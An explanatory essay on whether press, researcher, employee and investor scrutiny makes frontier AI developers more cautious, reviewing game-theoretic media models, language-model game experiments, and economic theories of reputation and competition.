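# Public scrutiny and reputational pressure on AI developers

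## Who watches AI developers and what a bad reputation costs them

Frontier developers are the few companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Journalists, academics, campaign groups and the companies' own employees watch these developers and publish much of what they find. One argument about AI policy is that this attention makes the companies behave better than they otherwise would.

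The argument makes three claims. First, outsiders can follow each company closely while only a few matter. Second, a company takes more care when it expects outsiders to find and publicise its failings. Third, as more developers enter the market, attention spreads thinner and each company has less to fear from it. Each claim could be true without the others. Close scrutiny might lead a company to hide its failings better without making its models safer. A crowded market could make companies careless mainly because speed matters more when rivals are close, rather than because each company gets less attention.

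Reputational pressure is the loss of customers, staff, investors or political goodwill that a company expects if the public learns of its conduct and dislikes it. A company can act on this expectation before any scandal happens. Caution means actions that outsiders can observe, that reduce harm and take the developer time or money, such as withholding, delaying or testing a system, restricting who can use it, or disclosing or correcting its faults, but not speeches about responsibility.

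### One cautious act, several possible causes

A developer that holds back a finished model may fear bad press, but it could also have other reasons. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists the reasons a company might have to develop AI responsibly: market forces, including the loss of reputation; liability law, under which injured people could sue and win; regulation, under which the company could be penalized for breaking a rule; and motives other than profit, such as managers and staff not wanting to hurt anyone.

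Commercial usefulness can also motivate safety work. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers first developed it for safety, but it also made chatbots more helpful, so a company would fund it even without press scrutiny. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has similarly argued that enterprise customers want models that are easy to control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, showed in an economic model that a firm may even delay out of self-interest, so that its rivals run the risky experiment first.

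Conviction is the hardest of these to analyze. Delaney and colleagues noted that the founders of all three leading companies were motivated in part by reducing large-scale AI risks, but left values out of their analysis because it was unclear how those values would translate into particular decisions. Askell and colleagues treated companies as profit-seekers for most of their argument, though they said they did not find this assumption plausible and that it could become self-fulfilling.

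Reputational pressure also differs from legal obligation, although politicians are involved in both. A company that tests a model because a statute requires it is obeying the law, while one that does so because it thinks a scandal would provoke such a statute is responding to reputational pressure.

### What each watcher can see

Reporters work from leaks, interviews and documents, including documents a company wrote for somebody else. Dyck and Zingales (2002) warned in *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media* that reporters' choice of what to cover can distort which companies come under pressure. Environmental groups in the United States got free coverage because news about pollution appeals to people, but the shareholder activist Robert Monks had to pay more than $100,000 for a single newspaper advertisement against the directors of the retailer Sears. AI coverage is probably skewed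 in a similar way, with a chatbot's offensive reply getting more space than a badly secured server.

Outside researchers can test a released model by sending it thousands of requests and recording its responses, but this reveals very little about models the company hasn't released. Some researchers get more access as external evaluators, which are organisations that a developer allows to test its models or examine its records and report on them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) covers several such arrangements: third-party audits, red-team exercises (in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses) and bounties for finding safety faults or biases. Developers decide who gets this access unless a law requires them to grant it.

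Scorecard makers rate several named companies on the same criteria, usually repeatedly over the years. They rely on the policies companies choose to publish, so they can tell what a company has promised much more easily than whether it kept the promise, and they may reward companies that write well. Older lists of industrial polluters had better evidence because US law required firms to disclose the chemical releases from each plant. Campaigners turned the figures into rankings with titles like *The Toxic 500*. Dyck and Zingales recounted that Allied, which ranked third in 1990, more than tripled its spending on pollution control and voluntary clean-up after the data came out.

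Incident databases collect reports of harm from AI systems. In interviews for *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024), a few practitioners said that the AI Incident Database of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, helped them win support for safety work inside their companies. These databases depend on someone noticing the harm, tracing it to an AI system and reporting it, but someone whom an algorithm wrongly denies a loan may never learn that an algorithm was involved.

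Employees can see which warnings managers received before a release and how they responded, while outsiders have to guess. But an employee of a large company may know only part of its work. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* says that staff scrutiny depends on employees knowing the scope of their employer's AI work and having safe channels for raising concerns about it.

Outsiders can't see much of a company's safety work. Delaney and colleagues counted 80 relevant papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and found none on how to limit the damage from a model that does not act as its developer intends. The companies may have neglected the subject, or they may have done the work but kept it from competitors or foreign governments, or had no interest in writing it up. A forum post, *On closed-door AI safety research*, suggests that a company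 may also withhold a result for the sake of its reputation, waiting until the public cares more about safety and will give the company more credit.

Even a developer's own staff cannot know what the company would have done if nobody had been watching, or detect dangers that nobody knows how to measure. Anthropic conceded in the filing for its share sale in October 2026 that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

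### Four routes from bad news to a cost

In a hypothetical case, a developer's testers warn that a new model can help a novice break into corporate networks. Managers release it on schedule. An employee gives the testers' memo to a newspaper, which prints it.

Some customers react first. A bank about to renew its contract asks for assurances and delays signing because its own network is at stake. Most people who use the chatbot to draft emails probably carry on. Some old evidence for that guess comes from tinned tuna. In 1988 US television networks showed a fishing boat killing hundreds of dolphins, and a boycott followed. In 1990 Heinz promised to sell only "dolphin-safe" tuna, and its two largest competitors did the same within hours. Yet marketing research cited by Dyck and Zingales found that shoppers would choose the cheaper tin over the dolphin-safe one to save a penny. People can be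 angry about a harm to others and still not pay to prevent it, and Askell and colleagues expected much of the harm from AI to fall on third parties. Customer pressure should therefore be strongest where a developer sells to a few large buyers who fear for themselves. Anthropic is in roughly that position. Boston 25 News reported that it depends on a small number of customers, including SpaceX and Microsoft, for a large part of its revenue.

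The memo also reaches people the developer wants to hire. Delaney and colleagues thought that a reputation for safety probably makes it easier to attract the best talent, and a candidate with several offers can turn down a company with bad press. Existing staff may also leave, and their departures can make the news. When an Anthropic researcher quit in September 2026 and accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives", Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* raised the question, for investors, of how lawyers would word such a risk in the company's share offering.

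Investors care about the memo to the extent that it changes what they expect to earn. They add up the lost contracts, the possible lawsuits and the delay to the next model, then ask for better terms or stay away. But investors can also punish caution. Dyck and Zingales pointed out that Heinz's shareholders may have been extremely unhappy with the dolphin-safe promise, and an investor who has paid for a fast-growing AI company may feel the same about a model the company doesn't release.

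Then a legislator reads the story. She calls the chief executive to a hearing and drafts a bill on cyber-security testing, partly because she thinks doing nothing would look bad. Her bill would also bind the developer's rivals, including any that listened to their testers. This is an effect of collective reputation, the good or bad name that a whole industry shares. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could damage the industry's standing and bring sweeping regulation, even if its own models did no harm. A shared reputation gives careful companies a reason to police careless ones. The US chemical industry's trade association did this by writing a code of safe practice and making it mandatory for members. A shared reputation also means that other companies bear part of the damage a careless company causes.

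Politics can harm a developer's reputation without any such exposure. According to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), the company warned that government measures against it could damage its relations with "customers, partners, employees, and investors". These are nearly the same routes to harm as those listed above, but the warning is weak evidence of how large the harm would be, because lawyers write such passages to cover whatever might happen. An expert on share offerings told CBS News, for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

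A bad reputation may also hurt a company's leaders personally. Dyck and Zingales put most weight on what managers' friends, families and neighbours think of them. Monks's advertisement called the Sears directors "non-performing assets", and his business partner said people at their country club were still laughing at them years later. Such shame can influence an executive even when the company loses no money.

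### What makes a market early

The claim about scrutiny is about an early market with few firms, well-known names, little binding law and products whose safety buyers cannot judge. A handful of specialist reporters can cover so few firms. Stories about well-known firms are easy to sell, and those firms have reputations to lose.

A developer's cautious act is harder to attribute to reputation in 2026 than it was in 2019, because regulation is now a more plausible alternative explanation. Askell and colleagues wrote in 2019 that AI-specific regulation hardly existed, but that has changed. Reuters reported that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce put export restrictions on two Anthropic models, and that Anthropic switched both off for all customers to comply.

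Askell and colleagues compared the buyer of an AI system to an airline passenger, who cannot inspect the aircraft's software. Such a buyer relies on others' reports to judge safety, which gives bad publicity unusual weight. A careless company that stays out of the news therefore looks as good as a careful one. The simulations in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) similarly showed that press coverage fails to encourage safe products when the reporting is unreliable, or when following the news or making a product safe costs too much.

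As the number of AI developers grows, each gets less public attention and faces more pressure to race. When one company cuts its safety testing to move faster, the others become less likely to come first, so they cut testing too. Askell and colleagues called this a race to the bottom, and assumed for the sake of argument that coming first carries at least a moderate advantage. OpenAI wrote in a post on safety cooperation that such rushing generally arises where outside regulation is weak or missing. A company under this pressure may care a great deal about its reputation and still refuse to slow down alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concluded from the share filing that Anthropic will pace its development only if the rest of the industry does. If developers become less cautious as their number grows, we therefore cannot tell from that decline alone whether reduced attention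 or racing caused it.

### How to tell whether reputation caused a cautious act

The cleanest evidence on the effect of publicity comes from cases where it is removed. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, used to identify poorly performing companies, ask them to change, and threaten to publish their names if they refused. In 1991 several chief executives persuaded it to try a gentler approach without the threat. Only 2 of the 12 companies it approached that year came to acceptable terms, and 3 resisted even a meeting. CalPERS went back to publishing names in 1992. The numbers are small, and the 1991 companies may have been unusually stubborn, but the legal position stayed the same while CalPERS dropped and then restored the threat of exposure.

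Larger studies try to make the same separation with statistics. Dyck and Zingales compared countries and found that companies respond more to environmental concerns where people read more newspapers, even after allowing for environmental regulation and national income. Newspaper circulation is a crude measure, though, and countries differ in many ways that these adjustments miss. *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, a later study of Russian companies by Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales, gives stronger evidence that coverage changes what companies do. An investment fund called Hermitage lobbied the foreign press about companies that mistreated their shareholders. The researchers used the fund's holdings at the start of the period to isolate the coverage that came from its lobbying, since the press might otherwise have covered the abuses that were easiest to reverse. Coverage still made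 a reversal more likely. It worked partly by damaging the companies' reputations abroad and partly by forcing regulators to act, so even a well-measured effect of publicity can include the effect of legal pressure.

If the developer with the leaked memo restricts its model a week after the story runs, the timing fits reputational pressure. To believe that explanation, one would want to know that no regulator had written to the developer, no customer had sued, and the restriction was not already in the release plan. Minutes or emails in which managers discuss the coverage would help a lot. So would evidence that a rival whose model had the same weakness, but whose testers' memo never leaked, did not restrict it. If the developer quietly lifted the restriction after reporters lost interest, while the weakness remained, that would be stronger evidence than anything it said at the time.

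A company can also respond to scrutiny by saying less. One practitioner interviewed for *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* described an employer that preferred to say nothing about responsible AI because claiming to practise it would draw attention. The number of cautious announcements can therefore fall while reputational pressure rises, and a researcher who looks only at announcements would conclude that the pressure isn't working. It is even harder to test whether having more rivals weakens the effect of reputational pressure. That test requires a developer whose press coverage dropped while its lead over competitors stayed about the same, and a record of what the developer then stopped doing.

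## Models of how news reports can make safety pay

Real cases rarely isolate the effect of publicity, so some researchers have built mathematical models in which they can change the news coverage and keep everything else the same. They can use such a model to work out how accurate the reporting would have to be, and how many people would have to act on it, before a company that cares only about profit would choose to make a safe product. The results don't show how any actual developer behaves.

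*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* is the most direct attempt to model how news reports can make safety profitable. It uses evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviors spread when people copy whoever is doing well. The model has no government, and its companies are motivated only by profit.

### What each side earns

In every round, one user meets one company, which the paper calls a creator. The creator has already made its product safe or unsafe, and the user must decide whether to adopt it without knowing which it is. Users follow one of four rules. Some always adopt and some never do. Others follow a reliable news outlet, which costs money but investigates creators and judges them correctly with probability q. The rest follow a free outlet that doesn't investigate, so its verdicts are no better than a coin toss.

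A creator gains b whenever a user adopts its product, safe or not. Making the product safe costs an extra c, which the creator pays even if nobody adopts. The table below uses b = 4 and c = 1. A safe product is worth 4 to the user and an unsafe one does 8 worth of damage, while the reliable outlet costs 1 and is right 90% of the time. (The paper's own figures are a tenth of these, so the ratios are the same.)

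| User's rule | User gets from safe product | User gets from unsafe product | Creator gets if safe | Creator gets if unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | 4 | −8 | 3 | 4 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Follow free outlet | 2 | −4 | 1 | 2 |
| Follow reliable outlet | 2.6 | −1.8 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

The first three kinds of user treat safe and unsafe creators alike, so with them safety only lowers the creator's payoff by 1. Only readers of the reliable outlet reward safety, adopting 90% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones.

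### How many readers it takes

Let x be the share of users who follow the reliable outlet. A safe creator sells to a fraction q of them and an unsafe creator to a fraction 1 − q. The safe creator's advantage in sales is therefore x(2q − 1)b, and safety pays only if this exceeds its cost:

**x(2q − 1)b > c**

With b = 4, c = 1 and q = 0.9, the left-hand side is 3.2x, so a developer gains from being safe once more than about 31% of users follow reliable reporting. A minority of users who follow such reporting can therefore protect everyone else.

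The share of users who must read the outlet rises sharply as its accuracy falls. It is 42% at q = 0.8 and 63% at q = 0.7. At q = 0.6, no share is enough, because the left-hand side can't rise above 0.8 even if every user reads the outlet. An outlet that is right six times in ten is better than guessing, but it takes too few sales away from unsafe creators to cover the cost of safety. The required share also rises with that cost. At 90% accuracy, it doubles to 63% if safety costs 2 instead of 1.

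The number of creators doesn't appear in the condition at all, although more of them could plausibly mean less accurate reporting on each.

### Why safety keeps breaking down

The condition treats x as given, but users in the model decide whether to pay for news by imitating each other. From time to time, a user compares their earnings with those of another user picked at random, and the more the other user earns, the more likely the first is to copy them. Creators copy each other in the same way, and nobody plans ahead. In the simulations, a few users and creators also switch strategy at random, so an abandoned strategy can come back.

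When nearly all products are safe, a reader of the reliable outlet earns 2.6 from a safe product, while someone who adopts everything earns 4. The reader earns less because the subscription costs 1 and the outlet sometimes warns against a good product by mistake. Users notice this and stop reading. Once readers fall below 31%, unsafe creators earn more than safe ones, and other creators copy them. The people who adopt everything start getting hurt, so reading becomes worthwhile again, safe creators recover, and the cycle repeats.

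By the table's figures, users do better adopting blindly than reading reports when more than about 82% of creators are safe. When fewer than about 41% are safe, reading isn't worthwhile and users do best to avoid AI products. If the share of safe creators falls that low before enough users resume reading, users may leave for good, and then no creator has any reason to pay for safety.

Scrutiny partly undermines itself when it works. A quiet year in the news could mean that developers have become careful, but readers could also lose interest during that year, and careful developers could start losing money relative to careless ones.

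Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Trust or Check?*, which models users who deal with the same company for ten rounds and check it themselves, without a press. When the cost of checking was low, developers settled on safe products. At a cost of 0.5 per check, against a benefit of 4 from a safe product, safety rose and fell in cycles. At a cost of 1, safety collapsed and users stopped adopting the products. Many of the same researchers built the media model, so this result is not independent confirmation.

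Their model suggests that users can soften the cycle by checking less often without stopping. In one strategy, users check every round until the developer has been safe three times in a row, then check a quarter of the time. When the developer is safe, this takes less than half the effort of constant checking. But Bashir and colleagues also found that when users adopt everything without checking, safe products last only if the penalty for unsafe ones exceeds the cost of safety, because developers don't risk losing these customers.

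### What the simulations found

The researchers ran the media model in two ways, solving equations for very large populations and simulating 100 users and 50 creators who copied one another. Both versions produced high levels of safety and adoption over a wide range of settings. On the table's scale, the researchers reported that safety collapsed when the cost of safety rose above about 2.5 or the cost of news rose above about 3.5.

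The first limit fits the condition above. At a cost of 2.5, 78% of users would have to follow the reliable outlet for safety to be profitable, and that share is hard to sustain when so many are tempted to stop paying.

The second figure looks too high, so the lower one is safer to use. Under the payoffs in the table, once the outlet costs more than about 2.1, users do better by either adopting everything or adopting nothing than by reading the outlet, whatever the share of safe creators. Reading it should then die out as a strategy. The published equations include a factor that the standard equations for four competing strategies don't have, which may explain the gap. The simulations of 100 users don't rely on those equations, but imitation in them is very noisy. A user who meets somebody better off by the full value of a safe product copies that person only about 60% of the time, so losing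 strategies can persist.

The outcome also depends on where the market starts. In one example, with safety costing 2 and news 0.5, a market where 50% of creators began safe went into lasting cycles, while one where 45% began safe collapsed, leaving only unsafe products that nobody adopted. The researchers tried 1,172,286 starting mixes at the table's settings, and 38.6% ended in collapse. This figure is a rough guide at best, because it comes from the equations with the extra factor. The smaller simulated populations regularly escaped collapse because random switching kept reintroducing safe creators and willing users.

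Nobody has measured x, q, b or c for a real AI developer. The researchers chose their values to explore what can happen, so we can't tell from the thresholds whether today's market is above or below them.

### Should reporters watch developers or regulators?

In the media model, the reliable outlet always exists and always does its job. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption and adds regulators. Its commentators, who include journalists and other opinion leaders, can pay to investigate and get the answer right, or save the money and guess. They gain reputation from correct advice and lose it from mistakes. Users either follow the commentators or never adopt AI.

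In one version of the model, the commentators report on developers. If they investigate and users listen, an unsafe developer sells nothing and earns 0. A safe developer earns 3.5, which is the gain from adoption of 4 minus the safety cost of 0.5. Developers can then remain safe without a working regulator. Regulators in the model do stop making an effort, because enforcement costs them money and there are no unsafe developers left to catch.

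In the other version, the commentators report on whether the regulator does its job, and users adopt when it does. An unsafe developer now makes the sale but pays a fine of 1.5, which leaves it with 2.5. The safe developer still earns 3.5, so its advantage shrinks from 3.5 to 1. The fine makes safety the better choice as long as it is larger than the cost of safety. Press coverage helps only by pushing the regulator to do its job.

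Commentators also need a reason to investigate. If everyone follows their advice and an uninformed guess is wrong half the time, investigating is worthwhile when it costs less than half the sum of the reward for being right and the penalty for being wrong. When Balabanova and colleagues made the reward and penalty small, factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased. The incentive also shrinks with the audience, so an outlet that loses its readers during a safe period has less reason to keep investigating, which would make the complacency problem worse.

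I would put less weight on the cheerful result for the first version than the numbers suggest.

Users in this model can't adopt blindly, and following the news doesn't reduce their payoff, so the complacency cycle can't start. In most of the reported runs, a user who adopts an unsafe product still gets a payoff of 0.8, while one who follows an accurate warning rejects the product and gets 0. Users would do better to ignore the warning if they could.

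### Language models as players

Balabanova and colleagues also had language models play the game. Four copies of the same model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large, played the regulator, developer, user and commentator. Each copy received the full list of payoffs and chose once between "Option A" and "Option B", neutral labels meant to keep the wording from influencing the choice.

The commentators investigated when the reputational reward was high enough. When there was no reward, a larger penalty for mistakes made them investigate more. Developers mostly chose safety when commentators watched them, but did so less reliably when commentators watched the regulator. Regulators mostly shirked in both versions. The theory predicted this when commentators watched developers, but predicted otherwise when they watched the regulator.

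A related experiment without any media shows how fragile such results are. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) let users see the regulator's reputation before deciding whether to trust an AI system. This encouraged trust and safe development when GPT-4o played the roles, but trust stayed low with Mistral Large. The researchers suggested that GPT-4o's choices might partly come from training data about real companies and regulators. If so, the results may reflect common opinion about the AI industry. Neither experiment is good evidence of how a company's managers would respond to a journalist.

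### Reports that reach the wrong company, or no company

Publicity rewards safety only if it distinguishes careful developers from careless ones. Even a true report that "AI chatbots are unsafe" may not help a developer that spent money on safety, because it lowers every developer's sales alike.

In the media model, the outlet is as likely to condemn a safe product as to miss an unsafe one, but real reporting may make one of these errors more often than the other. Suppose reporters never accuse a safe creator but catch only 30% of unsafe ones, because the rest never leak. Safe creators then sell to all readers, and unsafe ones sell to 70% of them. With b = 4 and c = 1, about 83% of users would have to follow the news before safety became more profitable, so even a press that made no false accusations could provide weak incentives.

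In the model, each user also follows only one outlet, so users never have to choose between contradictory reports. The outlets have no political or commercial bias. The researchers list both simplifications as limitations.

Blame can also fall on the company that uses a model rather than the one that trained it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gave the example of a travel agency whose chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency's name is on the chatbot, so the agency takes the reputational loss. In Tsoy's model, the developer still has some reason to invest in safety, because agencies will pay higher fees for safer AI. But the developer shares that gain with the agencies when they negotiate the fee, so it may invest too little. Tsoy left catastrophic risks out of the analysis.

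Independent certification could make it easier to tell which companies are safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues for using insurers as certifiers, since they lose money if they vouch for a dangerous product. Car insurers have done something similar by funding a research institute that publishes crashworthiness ratings.

### Users who can't leave

A warning hurts a creator only if users act on it. In the media model, every user who reads a warning stops using the product and loses only its benefit. A company that has built its software around one developer's AI model can't switch so easily.

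If only a fraction s of readers act on a warning and the others adopt anyway, safety pays when xs(2q − 1)b > c. With the same numbers as before and 90% accuracy, the required readership rises from 31% to 63% if only half of readers act on warnings. If fewer than about 31% act, safety doesn't pay even when everyone reads the reports. Finding out whether users do leave after scandals would require customer data.

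### When the harm falls on somebody else

The media model covers only harm to the person using the product, such as a patient who gets dangerous advice from a health chatbot. The researchers explicitly exclude wider harms, including copyright violations, biased decisions against minorities and political polarisation. This seriously limits the model if, as Askell and colleagues expected, much of the harm from AI falls on third parties.

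Suppose that an unsafe product is worth 4 to its user, the same as a safe one, and that strangers suffer all the damage. A user who adopts everything then always earns 4. After paying for the subscription, a reader of the reliable outlet earns 2.6 from a safe creator and loses 0.6 on average with an unsafe one, whose products the reader mostly turns down. Users therefore have no selfish reason to read the outlet, so x falls towards zero and the condition fails however accurate the reporting is.

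The developer with the leaked memo is close to this case, because most of its users lose nothing if a stranger uses the model to attack a hospital. The media model leaves out buyers who fear being harmed themselves, such as the bank, and users unwilling to benefit at other people's expense.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly, arrive late or are hard to trace. Harms that are late or hard to trace would also lower q, because an outlet can't report the source of a harm until someone has found it.

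Publicity could still work through employees, investors or politicians, none of whom appear in the media model. In the version by Balabanova and colleagues where commentators watch the regulator, a developer compares the fine with the cost of safety, regardless of the user's own losses. A regulator could base that fine on harm to people other than the user.

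## What theory and laboratory experiments predict when firms multiply

In the media models, each user deals with one company at a time, and the press is equally accurate whether there are five companies or fifty. Older economic research on reputation is more informative about the effect of the number of companies. In this research, a firm behaves well to protect its future profits, which new competitors may reduce.

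### When honesty pays

The economists Klein and Leffler proposed in 1981 that the prospect of future profits can keep a firm honest. As Vanin (2009) explains in *Competition, Reputation and Cheating*, buyers pay extra for quality they can't check in advance, and never return to a firm that cheated them. A firm that sells something worse than it promised saves money once but loses the profit on all its later sales, so it stays honest if those profits are worth more than the saving.

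Cheating doesn't always come to light. Fedele and Tedeschi (2014), in *Reputation and Competition in a Hidden Action Model*, allow for this by assuming that either every buyer hears about it or nobody does, with some probability of each. Let s be the one-time saving from cheating, q the chance of being caught, π the firm's profit per period, and δ the weight it puts on the next period compared with this one. (In the media models, q was the accuracy of a news outlet and s the share of readers who act on a warning.) A firm that is caught loses δπ next period, δ²π in the period after that, and so on, which adds up to δπ/(1 − δ). Honesty therefore pays if

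**s ≤ qδπ/(1 − δ)**

For an AI developer, cheating could mean releasing a model without the safety tests it had promised. The saving s would be the money and time the tests take. π includes only future profit, so a developer that loses money today may still have a reputation worth protecting.

New competitors can weaken this incentive by reducing each firm's profit and spreading the watchers' attention more thinly. A hypothetical example, not taken from the papers, shows how the two effects combine. Suppose N firms equally share industry earnings of 100 per period, and δ is 0.9. Watchers can follow four firms and catch half of the cheating there, but none elsewhere. If a firm can't tell whether it will be among the four, its chance of being caught is 2/N when there are at least four firms. Its expected loss from cheating is then (2/N) × 9 × (100/N), or 1,800/N².

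| Firms | Profit of each | Chance of being caught | Expected loss from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50% | 225 |
| 4 | 25 | 50% | 112.5 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 25% | 28.1 |
| 13 | 7.7 | 15% | 10.7 |
| 14 | 7.1 | 14% | 9.2 |

Going from four firms to eight cuts a firm's expected loss from cheating by three quarters. If cheating saves a firm 10, caution is more profitable with up to 13 firms, but not with 14. Much of the fall in expected loss occurs because watchers' attention is spread across more firms. If they could still catch half of all cheats regardless of the number of firms, caution would be more profitable with up to 45 firms.

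The example also assumes that cheating saves a small firm as much as a large one. That is plausible for testing a model, which costs about the same whether a thousand or a million people use it. But a smaller firm would save less by cutting safety work that grows with sales, such as reviewing reports of misuse. If the saving s started at 10 with four firms and fell in proportion to each firm's share, caution would again pay with up to 45 firms.

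Real industries rarely divide their profit or their press coverage equally. Suppose instead that four leaders hold 95% of the profit and get all the attention, while ten small firms share the rest. Each leader expects to lose about 107 by cheating, so it stays careful. Each small firm earns 0.5 per period and expects to lose nothing by cheating, because reporters don't cover it. Even if more reporters caught half of the small firms' cheating, each firm would still cheat, because it would expect to lose only 2.25 and save 10. Adding small firms therefore creates more careless developers without making the leaders any less careful.

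Fedele and Tedeschi reach a similar result by assuming that bad news spreads faster about big firms than about small ones. A firm with a larger market share can then credibly promise higher quality, because buyers know it would probably be caught breaking the promise. They support this assumption by noting that more financial analysts typically follow big firms, though this shows only that big firms get more attention, not that they behave better as a result.

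### Does free entry remove the profit at stake?

The example keeps the industry's total profit at 100 however many firms enter. The economist Joseph Stiglitz objected that with free entry there should be no such profit to protect. As Fedele and Tedeschi recount the argument, a newcomer can offer a slightly worse product at a much lower price while promising later prices high enough to give it a reason to stay honest. Customers switch to the newcomer, other firms copy it, and competition removes the extra profit. Every firm then gains by cheating, buyers expect this, and no firm can sell high quality.

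Shapiro's earlier answer, from 1983, was that new firms first sell at a loss to build a reputation, and their later profits only repay that investment. An honest firm then has later profits to lose, even though it only breaks even over its lifetime. But Vanin points out that this result depends on buyers expecting new products to be worse, on average, than they are.

Fedele and Tedeschi offer a different reply, in which buyers understand that a firm with very thin margins has little to lose and so treat an unusually low price as a warning. Undercutting then drives customers away, and honest firms keep their profits even though anyone may enter the market. The equilibrium also relies on a social convention about the lowest quality people will accept.

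This reply assumes that AI customers know roughly what each developer's costs are, which is a lot to expect. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, noted that developers were already selling access to their models at deep discounts. A low price could mean that a developer is cutting corners or that its investors are paying for growth.

### When rivals make a firm more honest

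Competition also lets dissatisfied customers switch to another firm. Bar-Isaac (2004), in *Imperfect competition and commitment*, compares the cost of behaving well with the difference between what a firm earns with a good reputation and with a bad one. A firm with a bad reputation may still sell a lot if it is a monopolist, but it can lose most of its business if it has several good rivals, so a moderate amount of competition may make firms more careful.

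In Bar-Isaac's model, one firm is tempted to cheat by selling low quality, and its rivals always produce high quality. Buyers discover the firm's quality only after purchase, and once it has cheated they never trust it again. The table below applies his formulas to illustrative values. High quality is worth 1 and costs 0.2 per unit to make, low quality is worth 0.7 and costs nothing to make, and the firms' products are as similar as the model allows. The firm values the next period at 70% of this one. The gains and losses are percentages of what it earns in one honest period.

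| Rivals | One-time gain from cheating | Later loss from cheating | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 55% | No |
| 1 | 89% | 102% | Yes |
| 3 | 164% | 175% | Yes |
| 4 | 206% | 201% | No |

A disgraced firm with no rivals keeps 77% of the profit it would earn by staying honest, so it loses too little to be deterred from cheating. With three rivals, it keeps only 25%. But honest profits also shrink as rivals enter, which makes the one-time gain from cheating larger by comparison. With four or more rivals, cheating is more profitable than staying honest. The exact thresholds depend on the chosen values, but Bar-Isaac proves that honesty can't be sustained when there are enough rivals.

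Other models predict different effects of competition. Vanin reports that a 2005 version of Bar-Isaac's work contains an example where a firm stays honest if rival products are very different or very similar, but not if they are in between. In Vanin's own model, firms enter, choose a lasting level of quality and sell in two rounds. Cheats make money in the first round, then leave when buyers find them out. Closer substitutes make cheating more attractive, because tougher competition lowers honest firms' profits in both rounds but cheats' profits in only one. The number of firms has no clear effect on average quality, because each honest entrant makes cheating relatively more profitable and each cheat makes honesty relatively more profitable.

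For AI developers, the similarity of products matters as well as their number. Ten developers that each serve a different profession may put less pressure on one another than three that sell nearly identical chatbots.

The most optimistic recent theory does not involve reputation. *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers* (Wolitzky, MIT, July 2026) studies sellers who choose their quality once and charge a fixed price. Buyers decide what to buy after seeing an imperfect signal of each product's quality, such as a test result or a demonstration. If there were only one seller and buyers always bought from it, it would lower its quality, so they have to reject its product when the signal looks bad, even though in equilibrium the product is acceptable.

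More sellers reduce this problem because each must look better than the rest to make a sale. If a seller's chance of looking best is proportional to its quality, as in a special case of one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller that cuts its quality by a tenth loses about 5% of its sales with one rival and 9% with nine.

The outcome depends on how informative the signals are and how many sellers there are. If buyers learn too little from even the best possible signal, they buy nothing, however many sellers there are. With moderate competition, quality stays at the lowest level worth paying for, but additional sellers allow buyers to be less suspicious and buy more often. Wolitzky calls this the trust effect. With fierce competition, buyers always choose the product that looks best, and quality rises with the number of sellers.

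The result conflicts with the 1,800/N² example mainly because Wolitzky's buyers get an equally clear signal about every seller. A hospital comparing twelve AI systems would need twelve independent test reports, and thinly spread watchers might not produce them. The reports would also have to show how safe each system is. If the hospital can judge a system's usefulness but not its safety, competition will push developers to improve usefulness.

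A laboratory experiment gives some support to the idea that choice helps. In *Competition fosters trust*, Huck, Lünser and Tyran (2012) had people play a trust game, in which one player, the trustor, can hand money to another, the trustee, who can share the resulting gain or keep it. When trustees were anonymous, trustors didn't trust them, and the trustees weren't trustworthy. When trustors could identify trustees, who could then build a reputation, efficiency quadrupled, but only to a third of what full cooperation would have achieved. Showing trustors every trustee's complete history had no further effect. Letting trustees compete almost eliminated the trust problem when trustors had some minimal information about them.

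This suggests that publishing more about each AI developer may do little if customers can't switch to another one. But bystanders harmed by somebody else's AI model didn't choose its developer, unlike the person at risk of being cheated in a trust game, who chooses the trustee.

The effect of competition also depends on which side competes. *When trustors compete for the favour of a trustee* (2013) found that competition among trustors reduced the share that trustees gave back in one-shot trust games. Customers who compete for access to a scarce, highly capable model may be in a similar position.

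### When firms share a reputation

Anthropic's warning to investors about an incident at any frontier developer points to a further problem. If the public blames the whole industry for one firm's incident, a careful firm bears the full burden of its precautions but gets only part of the benefit.

Winfree and McCluskey, in *Collective Reputation and Quality*, model this with fruit growers. Shoppers know Washington apples by their state rather than by their grower, so the price depends on a shared reputation, R, which slowly follows the average quality of past apples. With N growers, quality settles where

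**p′(R) = (1 + rN/γ) × c′(quality)**

The left-hand side is how much the price rises when the shared reputation improves slightly, and c′ is the cost of slightly better quality. The growers' discount rate is r, and γ is how fast buyers learn about changes in quality. With more growers or slower learning, the bracket is larger, so growers produce lower quality.

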